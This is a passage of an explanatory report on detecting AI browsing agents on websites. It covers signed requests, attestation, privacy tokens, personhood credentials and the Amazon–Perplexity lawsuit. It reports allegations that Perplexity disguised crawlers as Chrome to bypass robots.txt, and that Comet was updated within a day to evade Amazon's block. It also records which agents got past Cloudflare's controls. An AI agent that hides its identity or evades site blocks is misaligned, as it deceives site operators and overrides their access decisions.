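When a site cannot fetch the key, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified rather than invalid. Otherwise, a fault on one operator's website could make all its agents look like impostors.

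Someone who captures a signed request can reuse the signature until it expires. A signature that covers only the site's name works for any page on that site. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare recommends about a minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on the personal website natielimelech-en.pages.dev. An operator whose private key leaks can only remove the public key from its website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

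### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed the request, but not that the operator is honest, that the visit is harmless or that the agent's user approved it. An operator with a bad reputation can start again under a new web address, and the protocol does not try to prevent this.

A shop that receives a signed request from a cloud agent also doesn't learn which of the provider's customers sent the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes verifying the end user's identity from its work. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person.

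The charter also excludes ways to distinguish people from bots that don't take part. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, because most requests carry no signature.

Signatures can make detection harder among the remaining visits. In the earlier example of a million visits, 2,000 of them by agents, 84% of the flagged visits were human. If half of those agent visits are signed and the site handles them separately, the same detector catches 950 of the remaining agent visits but still flags 9,980 human ones, so the human share of flagged visits rises to 91%.

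### The standard and who uses it in late 2026

The IETF chartered the group in October 2025 and gave it until April 2026 to submit the main standard for approval. The group missed that deadline, and the draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google did not become a working group document until 1 September 2026.

Some members doubted the plan from the start. According to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting (IETF, 2025), several engineers wanted to define the problem before discussing a solution. One of them, Kevin O'Connor, expected the plan to do the web more harm than good.

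*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a rival proposal, addresses the worry that sites will admit only a few famous companies. It suggests that a bot's operator register with an "anchor", an organisation that checks, for example, that the operator is a real company. A site would learn that the anchor had vouched for the bot, but not which bot it was. The site could still cap each bot's requests, but it could not block one particular operator or audit what a particular bot had done. If registration were cheap, a bot could also collect several credentials and exceed the cap. The working group's July 2026 meeting agenda gave each proposal 40 minutes (IETF, 2026).

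Some companies already sign requests, although the standard is not finished. In April 2026 Cloudflare named OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud division AWS and itself as companies that sign requests from their platforms. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that do not take part. OpenAI belongs to both groups because it makes Atlas.

The difference is probably related to where the software runs. A cloud agent's provider can keep its private key on its own servers. A local agent would need either a key on every user's computer, where users could copy it, or a signature from the provider for each request. Signing would also reveal to the site that software was acting in the user's account, which the user may not want.

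### A test of Cloudflare's free controls

In the test mentioned above, Wang and colleagues used two of Cloudflare's free controls to see what happens when a site relies on agents to identify themselves. One blocks chosen AI crawlers and assistants by name, and the other blocks all AI bots. The table shows the result for each agent with both controls on.

| Agent | Runs on | What Cloudflare blocked | Completed the tasks |
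|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | User's device | Nothing | Yes |
| Browser Use | User's device | Nothing | Yes |
| Skyvern | User's device | Nothing | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | User's device | Separate requests from Anthropic's servers | Yes |
| Comet | User's device | Separate requests from Perplexity's servers | Yes |
| ChatGPT's cloud agent | Provider's servers | Some requests | Yes |
| Manus | Provider's servers | The agent itself | No |

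Cloudflare's log for Claude and Comet showed blocked requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from the companies' servers, while the agents carried on in the local browser. A site's owner reading the log might wrongly conclude that the controls had kept both agents out.

Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the controls probably recognised it by the identity it declares.

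A rule that blocks only agents that declare themselves gives agents a reason to stay silent. Suppose 30 of 100 shops refuse declared agents, while detection stops silent ones at 10. A declared agent can then use 70 shops and a silent one 90. Declaring gives an agent more access only if detection stops silent agents at more sites than refuse declared ones. An owner who wants agents to declare themselves must therefore either treat declared agents better than silent ones or catch more of the silent ones, which means wrongly blocking more people.

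Some operators have other reasons to sign. Cloudflare observes that large crawlers and platforms often accept being identifiable in return for predictable access. At the November 2025 meeting, Martin Thomson said authentication is partly meant to let sites offer bots better service. But since September 2026, Cloudflare's default for new sites has blocked user-directed agents on pages with advertising, which gives operators a reason not to declare their agents there.

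### Device attestation

Sites can also ask visitors for proof, such as device attestation, a signed statement from a device or browser maker that the visitor uses approved hardware or software. Typically, the site sends a random number, and a protected chip in the phone signs it together with a report on the phone's system software. The site checks the signature against the maker's public key. A program imitating a phone has no such chip, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old answer.

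In April 2026, Google introduced a challenge that depends on approved phones, as part of a service called Cloud Fraud Defense. When the system flags a visitor as suspicious, it can show a QR code to scan with a phone. Google claims that a scan proves a person is present and stops AI agents from taking over accounts, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Android phones need version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, Google's own background software. iPhones running iOS 15.0 to 16.4 need a separate app.

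The scan shows that a suitable phone took part. This may well stop an unattended attack, because a program trying a million stolen passwords cannot easily supply a phone each time. But it does not show who will control the rest of the visit, since a person can scan the code and then let an agent use the laptop, just as they could solve a CAPTCHA for it.

Phones running Android versions without Google's software fail the new reCAPTCHA phone check by default, according to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026). CyberInsider names GrapheneOS, CalyxOS and /e/OS, which people often choose for privacy. People without a smartphone cannot scan the code that the check uses. Google describes the check as an experimental preview and, for now, still offers picture and audio puzzles to people who cannot complete it. But agents can attempt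 those puzzles too, so a site that wants the full benefit of the phone check has a reason to remove the puzzles.

### Privacy-preserving access tokens

An access token lets a visitor prove that they passed an earlier check, without letting the site connect the two visits. Cloudflare has supported one such system, Privacy Pass, since 2019. An "attester" checks the visitor, for example by having them solve a CAPTCHA. An "issuer" then signs tokens, and the browser can later redeem one at a site that trusts the issuer.

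The issuer must not be able to recognise a token it has signed, or it could follow the visitor around the web. Blind signatures prevent this. In a simplified version of one type, all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a public number *N*. The issuer also has a public number *e* and a private number *d*, chosen so that raising any number smaller than *N* to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the original number back.

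The browser picks a random token *m* and a second random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, *m*ᵈ × *r*. The browser divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on *m*, which a site can check by raising it to the power *e* to get *m*. The issuer saw only *m* × *r*ᵉ, which could have come from any token with a suitable *r*, so it cannot recognise *m* when the browser presents it to a site. A site may still recognise the visitor by other means, such as an IP address or a cookie.

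Privacy Pass now handles billions of tokens a day on Cloudflare's network, mainly for services that hide their users' IP addresses. Cloudflare describes several limits. Each token works only once, and nobody can cancel tokens already issued. If a visitor receives 100 tokens and starts abusing a site after using two, the other 98 still work. Sites also cannot tell an issuer that its tokens came from bad visitors, which makes it hard for new issuers to earn trust.

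Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced on 22 June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify, should fix some of these problems. According to Mozilla (2026), the project exists because people who browse in a private window, use a VPN or turn up their fingerprinting protection keep running into CAPTCHAs, block pages and demands to register.

In PACT, an anchor that already knows the visitor vouches for them once. The website, or a company working for it, then gives the browser a credential with an allowance of credit. *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a presentation by Samuel Schlesinger of Google, describes how the browser spends credit with each request and gets a refund if the site sees no problem. A site can cut off an abusive visitor by refusing the refund, without knowing who the visitor is.

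None of this shows that the visitor is a person, and PACT's designers do not intend it to. Cloudflare says in its press release that PACT will help "humans and bots prove that their traffic is not malicious". An early IETF draft of the underlying design includes software that acts on a user's behalf as one of its uses. A local agent could therefore spend its user's tokens legitimately.

### Personhood credentials

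A personhood credential is a token that shows its holder is one real person without revealing who they are. It builds on anonymous credentials, an idea the cryptographer David Chaum developed in the 1980s. The second part of Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* explains that an issuer usually checks the person's identity first, perhaps from a passport. The person can then show the credential to websites without identifying themselves.

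A site that wants to allow one account per person has to notice when the same credential comes back. Rescorla and Barnes describe a solution for bots that would also work for people. The credential contains a secret number, and the browser computes a tag from that secret, the site's name and the current time period:

tag = F(secret, site, period)

The browser computes a tag from the secret in a person's credential, the site and the time period, using a function F that nobody can run backwards. The same person always gets the same tag on the same site in the same period, so the site can refuse a second account. The tag is different on another site, so the two sites cannot use tags to compare records. The browser also sends a mathematical proof that the tag came from a genuine credential, without revealing the secret.

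Requiring visitors to show a credential from an issuer that has checked they are a person would be a strong defence against a fraudster who wants a thousand accounts, who would need a thousand people's credentials. It would be weaker if several issuers each gave the same person a credential. It would not detect agents, because the site learns only that an issuer once checked a person and that someone or something now has access to that person's credential. The holder could have lent it, sold it or left an agent running in a browser that stores it.

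People without an accepted identity document could not get a credential, and those with one may have reason to worry about their privacy. The first part of Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* (2026) warns that badly built identity checks could record everything a citizen does online. It adds that sites funded by advertising would have a strong incentive to keep identity data, because proof of a real human audience becomes more valuable as bots multiply.

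### Why none of these proofs identifies who is clicking

All three kinds of proof remain accurate when a local agent does the clicking, because the device is genuine, the browser's tokens are valid and the credential belongs to a real person. A site could ask for a fresh fingerprint or face scan before a payment, which would show that someone was present at that moment but not who had chosen the product or filled in the form.

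A device maker could in principle go further and certify that each click came from a physical touch or mouse. But voice control, switch devices and some other assistive tools also produce clicks through software, so a site that required this certification would shut out the people who depend on them. If those tools were exempted, the maker would have to decide which programs count as assistive.

| Proof | What the site learns | What it does not learn | Who cannot supply it |
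|---|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | An approved device or browser took part | Whether a person or software is using it | People with open operating systems, unapproved browsers or old devices |
| Access token | A trusted party has vouched for this visitor | Whether a person or an agent is spending the token | People whose browser does not support tokens, or for whom no accepted party will vouch |
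| Personhood credential | An issuer checked one real person | Whether that person is present | People with no accepted identity document |

### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023, Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a form of attestation for the whole web. A site could have asked a visitor's browser for a signed statement that its software and device were genuine. Critics objected that whoever signed the statements would decide which browsers and operating systems could use the web. A new browser, or an old one with its own engine such as Pale Moon, would need approval from a company that might be its competitor. Google dropped the proposal after the backlash. Hashim (2026) argues in *Google’s New reCAPTCHA QR System Locks Out Privacy-Focused Android Users* that the QR check revives the idea.

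The comparison is partly fair because both approaches favor devices that a large company approves. But the QR check applies only to visitors who look suspicious, and other puzzles remain available. The objection would fully apply if Google withdrew those puzzles.

rud.is (2026) makes a similar case against PACT, and predicts how it could turn into attestation. If tokens are valuable, people will collect them in bulk and sell them. Issuers will then want stronger evidence before they give tokens out, and the obvious evidence is approved hardware. The same post points out that Tor users, alternative browsers, feed readers, web archives and security researchers often have no relationship with any issuer. This is a forecast about a system that nobody has yet deployed widely, but the incentive it describes is real.

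Proof can also concentrate errors on the people who lack it. Suppose a site gets 998,000 visits from people, 90% of which come with a token, and it runs its detector only on the rest. At a 1% false positive rate, wrongly flagged visits fall from 9,980 to 998. But the site's owner now receives few complaints and may choose a stricter threshold. If the false positive rate rises to 10%, the site again wrongly flags 9,980 visits, all from people without tokens.

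### Cloudflare's case for a different question

Cloudflare argued in an April 2026 post that sites should stop trying to sort visitors into bots and humans. Owners really want to know whether traffic is an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify its load, or whether someone is cheating their advertisers.

The post describes a "rate limit trilemma", in which an access control system can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back under another identity. Logging in through an account with a large company makes people accountable but reveals their activity to that company. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs rules and someone to enforce them, and Cloudflare knows of no widely used example.

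Cloudflare therefore proposes treating two kinds of traffic differently. Operators that send many requests from known infrastructure can sign them, since they have little need for privacy. People and the assistants acting for them each send few requests and need anonymity, so they should prove good behaviour with tokens. Without such a system, Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account before showing anything, which would end arrangements such as three free articles a month.

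This approach fits sites whose main problem is volume or abuse. It is less convincing for sites that need human visitors, such as a paid survey or a page funded by advertisers who want human readers. An agent that fills in one survey stays within any reasonable limit, yet its answers are worthless to the researcher. Such sites would still have to guess which visitors are people. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells the filtering that would check the signatures and tokens.

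Cloudflare acknowledges in the post that a system built to check one thing can later be used to check another. A token that means "solved a CAPTCHA" could come to mean "has an Apple or Google account", which would exclude people on less common platforms. Cloudflare suggests a test for any new method: whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. It writes that "we should stop" if attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

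Cloudflare's existing challenges have already wrongly blocked users of Pale Moon and other rare browsers. Whether PACT avoids this will depend on which anchors websites accept, and on whether someone with a home-built browser and no account at a large company can find an anchor that will vouch for them.

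## The arguments that detection will not keep agents out

Current AI agents type, scroll and click in ways that few people do, so a site that can watch a visitor for a minute or more can often recognise an agent. Many people still expect detection to fail against agents, or think sites should stop trying to keep them out. Their arguments concern permission, the evidence visitors can present, how fast agents change and the money shops lose by blocking customers. These arguments are all stronger for an agent that places one order for one customer than for software that attacks a site thousands of times.

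### The agent as its user's delegate

The delegation argument concerns a customer who already has an account at a shop. If the shop has agreed to let this customer in, customers are free to choose their own tools, and an agent working in the customer's browser is one of those tools, then the shop has already admitted the agent.

Perplexity defends Comet, its browser with a built-in agent, on these grounds. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) presented the technical case to a US appeals court on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), Mozilla and three other organisations. According to the brief, only the ordinary browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The agent, called the Assistant, reads the displayed page and takes directions from Perplexity's servers, which never receive the user's password.

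Amazon rejects the argument that a customer's right to use its store extends to the customer's tools. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that apps which buy from other businesses for their users should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). She compared them to food delivery apps, which have to deal with restaurants on the same terms.

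The comparison fits some agents better than others. Muse, Meta's cloud agent, contacts Amazon from Meta's servers, much as a delivery company comes to the restaurant itself. Comet's requests come from the customer's own computer, so it is more like a customer who walks in with a shopping list someone else wrote. Even so, Comet can send information from a customer's account pages to Perplexity. A shop may reasonably distinguish between a customer who sees one account and a company whose software handles pages from many accounts.

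The argument that an agent stands in for its user is about permission, so it doesn't make agents any harder to detect. A shop could accept the argument and still notice from the missing pointer movement that software is clicking.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Perplexity had already used the delegation argument in a dispute about software on its own servers. On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare accused it of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, and had used robots.txt, a file of instructions that bots can ignore, to tell all bots to stay out. It then asked Perplexity questions about the sites and got answers containing details from their pages. When Cloudflare asked ChatGPT similar questions, OpenAI's software read the file and stopped.

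According to Cloudflare, sites that refused Perplexity's declared crawlers then received requests from software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare put this traffic at three to six million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity replied that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is different from crawling the web to build a database. It also said that most of the undeclared requests Cloudflare attributed to it came from another company's automated browser service, and that it used this service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

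If that correction is right, the disguised traffic was about a hundredth of Cloudflare's estimate, but the correction doesn't explain the answers about the test sites. Saying that Perplexity was acting for its users doesn't explain them well either, because Perplexity already had a declared name, Perplexity-User, for requests it makes on a user's behalf. Its software could have used that name and accepted a refusal. A reader's permission to open a page may extend to an assistant without allowing the assistant to hide who runs it.

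The dispute offers some support for detection. Cloudflare reported that its bot score had already marked the undeclared requests as automated and that they could not pass its challenges. But if Perplexity's correction is right, Cloudflare detected the automation but attributed most of it to the wrong operator.

### Evidence that an agent can borrow

A site can demand only evidence that its ordinary visitors can give. If it accepts a home internet address, a current browser, an established account or a phone scan, anyone who can provide these can let an agent use them too.

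Checks that run without a puzzle are especially vulnerable. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Gates* that the results of some invisible challenges depended on the browser's account history, not the visitor's behavior. Such a check can admit an agent in a browser that its owner has used for years and block a person with a new laptop.

The argument covers only what a visitor has. An agent still has to produce its own clicks, and the behavioural studies used those clicks to detect agents, though this may not keep working.

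A person also has only limited evidence to lend an agent: one phone, one main account and perhaps two or three payment cards. A fraudster who wants 50,000 accounts needs far more of each. The argument is therefore nearly decisive for one agent acting for one person, but much weaker for large-scale abuse.

### Agents change and detectors learn from their own records

Agents may adapt quickly to attempts to block them. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update designed to evade it.

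When a site blocks an agent, users' tasks fail, so the developer soon finds out and can change the agent for every user with one update. The site gets much poorer feedback. It can investigate the visits it flagged, but it records an agent that passes for a person as a person.

Suppose a site receives 2,000 agent visits a month and recognises agents by their missing pointer movement. In the first month, 1,500 visits come from an old version of the agent that never moves the pointer and 500 from a new version that does, so the site catches 75% of them. A month later most users have updated, the proportions are reversed, and the site catches 25%. Flagged visits have fallen from 1,500 to 500, which the site could mistake for a drop in agent traffic. If it retrains its detector on its own records, it will also treat every visit by the new version as an example of human behaviour.

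Detection companies can get around this without waiting for agents to reveal themselves. They can install Comet or Claude for Chrome, run it on a test site and know who made each click, as the researchers in Davis and Munich did with the agents they studied. This works for any publicly available agent, but not for private software. The alternative is to check unflagged visits at random, which takes a lot of work to find a few agents. If agents make 0.2% of a million visits, a random 1% sample contains about 20 agents and 9,980 people.

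Deliberate evasion also carries legal risk for an identifiable company. Amazon's complaint cites the 24-hour update against Perplexity. But the threat of a lawsuit would not prevent changes made for innocent reasons, such as improving pointer control.

Vendors can update their detectors faster too, but this risks blocking people. One Turnstile update, for example, broke verification for some users of the privacy browser Helium. A vendor that responds to each new agent version within a day has less time to test its changes in rare browsers.

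### What blocking costs a shop

Even a site that can recognise agents may not want to turn them away. A shopping agent is often acting for a buyer, and when Amazon sued Perplexity, Perplexity replied that easier shopping would bring Amazon more orders.

A stricter detector also blocks more people by mistake, and the lost sales add to the cost of blocking. In an earlier example, a shop that lowered its threshold caught 900 more agents and wrongly flagged about 8,000 more people. If 3% of each group would have bought something, at a profit of $10 each, and nobody comes back, the shop loses $270 on agents and $2,400 on people, or about $3 for each additional agent it stops. The stricter threshold loses money unless an average agent visit does at least that much harm.

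Amazon is the obvious counterexample, since it blocked Muse in September 2026. Constantin reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass the personalisation on its pages and show people products without regard to their history. Amazon also sells advertising on those pages and offers its own shopping assistant. EFF argues in its brief that letting site owners police the tools people use would undermine competition. Amazon's size also means it can expect many customers to return and shop by hand after their agents are blocked, which a small shop can't count on.

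Publishers have less to lose by blocking agents, because a page funded by advertising earns little from software that ignores advertisements. The incentive argument therefore helps predict which sites will open to agents, but it offers little reassurance to agent developers whose users mainly read the news.

### Bots built for the job

Much of the abuse that worries site owners doesn't involve AI agents. The security vendor Castle argues in *While anti-bot vendors talk about AI agents* that someone testing stolen passwords on 50,000 accounts is unlikely to ask Comet to log in to each one, and instead builds a program, as before. Castle thinks AI's more immediate effect is to help attackers write and maintain those programs faster, so a site may face an attack that AI helped build without any AI agent visiting it.

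Castle gives no figures and sells protection against this kind of abuse, but its reasoning is plausible. A language model that analyzes a page before each click is slow and expensive compared with a fixed script, and agents that drive a browser are still rare in web traffic.

Imperfect detection can still make attacks with stolen passwords unprofitable. If a login attempt costs an attacker a tenth of a cent, one stolen password in 200 works, and each working account sells for $2, then an attempt that reaches the login form is worth one cent on average. If the site blocks 90% of attempts, the attacker pays for ten to get one through, which also costs one cent and leaves no profit. At a detection rate of 50%, the attacker still makes money. The same detector barely affects the use of shopping agents, because someone whose agent fails to place a single order would place it by hand.

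The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of failing. But software that gets through once may get through every time until the vendor notices, and Castle reports that attackers have worked out how to satisfy many major detection systems directly. The effective detection rate against these attackers could be near zero. Castle therefore offers little reassurance about detection in general, and argues that vendors should fix this failure before they try to classify the intentions of shopping assistants. It suggests measuring results that a customer can check, such as the number of fake accounts and the volume of password attacks that reach the login form.

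### Limits that apply whoever is clicking

A site can also restrict what any visitor may do. Suppose a concert promoter allows four tickets per account and per payment card. A reseller who wants 1,000 tickets needs 250 accounts and 250 cards, whether software or people do the buying. A fan whose agent buys two tickets breaks no rule, and the promoter doesn't need to know that an agent was involved.

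Each limit has to match the abuse. Capping failed logins per account does little against stolen passwords, because the attacker tries only one or two on each account. Requiring an emailed code for logins from unfamiliar devices works better. A local agent in the owner's browser would pass because the device is familiar, while a thief elsewhere would also need access to the owner's email. Limits on accounts and payments are also fairer than limits on IP addresses, which can restrict hundreds of phone users who share one.

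These rules still catch innocent people, such as a teacher who needs 30 tickets for a class. But the promoter can state the rule, and the teacher can ask for an exception. A Pale Moon user stuck in a verification loop got no explanation and had no one to ask.

Limits on visitors' behavior fail where a single visit does the damage, as with a paid survey. They also work best when visitors have accounts, so a site that relies on them may start requiring a login for pages people could once read anonymously.

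### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon went to court after its barrier failed to keep Comet out. It sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The case relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal act, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

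In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon while the case continued. She rejected the delegation argument, holding that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even when the user consents, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal and threw it out on 4 August 2026.

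The appeal depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The judges held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, but the user's own computer communicates with Amazon, so the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. The judges rejected the California claim for the same reason. They found the clearest account of the Assistant's design in the EFF brief, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

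The judges also had to deal with an earlier case that Facebook had won against Power Ventures. In that case, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since it included the possibility that the Assistant would not pick the best price. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make customers criminally liable for using an agent.

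The delegation argument therefore succeeded, but on narrow grounds. Cooley notes that the result could change if a company had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly. Muse's browser runs on Meta's servers, so Meta could not count on the same reasoning.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. According to Constantin, it accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by the activity of Perplexity's own servers. Evidence that those servers do contact Amazon would undermine the ruling's main premise. Before the appeal ruling, Chesney had set the trial for 27 September 2027, according to Miller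 (2026) in *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*.

### What a court can do that a detector can't

A court can order a company to change its product, so that a website does not have to judge every visit. If Chesney's order had taken effect, Perplexity would have had to stop its agent on Amazon for all Comet users. Amazon would not have needed to judge their clicks or make people shopping by hand prove they were human, even if the agent moved the mouse exactly as a person does.

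Such an order affects only companies that a court can find and that have something to lose. It would do little to stop an agent that a customer assembles from free software, and nothing to stop a fraudster who is already breaking the law.

Amazon can also use contract law, and the judges noted that it can still regulate access through its terms of service. When Amazon blocked Muse, users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated its Conditions of Use, which they had agreed to. But to enforce those terms against individual customers, Amazon has to find out which of them use agents, and for local agents that again means relying on behavioural signals. Errors would also do more harm, because a customer wrongly flagged for navigating by keyboard could lose an account, with its order history and stored purchases, instead of having to solve a puzzle.

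Law professor Eric Goldman raises the same concern about users in a comment under McCarthy's article. He asks whether Amazon could pursue Perplexity's customers if Perplexity is not responsible. He also cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which by his reading supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. That case suggests Amazon might still beat Perplexity on grounds other than hacking.

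### A right to use an agent

The judges decided only that Perplexity was unlikely to have broken two hacking laws. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges focused on who accessed Amazon's site and not on whether Perplexity had authorisation. The ruling doesn't give people a right to use an agent as their browser, and nothing in it would force Amazon to let an agent in. Amazon blocked Muse without a court order.

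The judges showed some sympathy for users, writing that the ban on Comet would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). EFF's brief goes further and objects to giving companies "veto power" over how the public reaches information on their sites. That objection is strongest for people who depend on software to use the web. Someone who can't operate a mouse might shop through an agent, and a shop that bans agents would turn that person away.

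Goldman sees good arguments on both sides. Server operators need the power to refuse visitors so they can fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need. He also thinks it would be bad if people had to check a site's terms before every visit to avoid legal trouble.

A workable right to use an agent would probably have to be narrow. A shop could keep any limit it applies to people, such as four tickets per customer, but could not refuse a customer only for using an agent. Shops would then have less reason to judge people by how they type. Exams and paid surveys would need an exemption because they depend on a person doing the work. A shop would still have to find out whether the account's owner or a thief sent the agent. It could ask the owner to confirm an unusually large order, a sensible precaution when a person places the order too.
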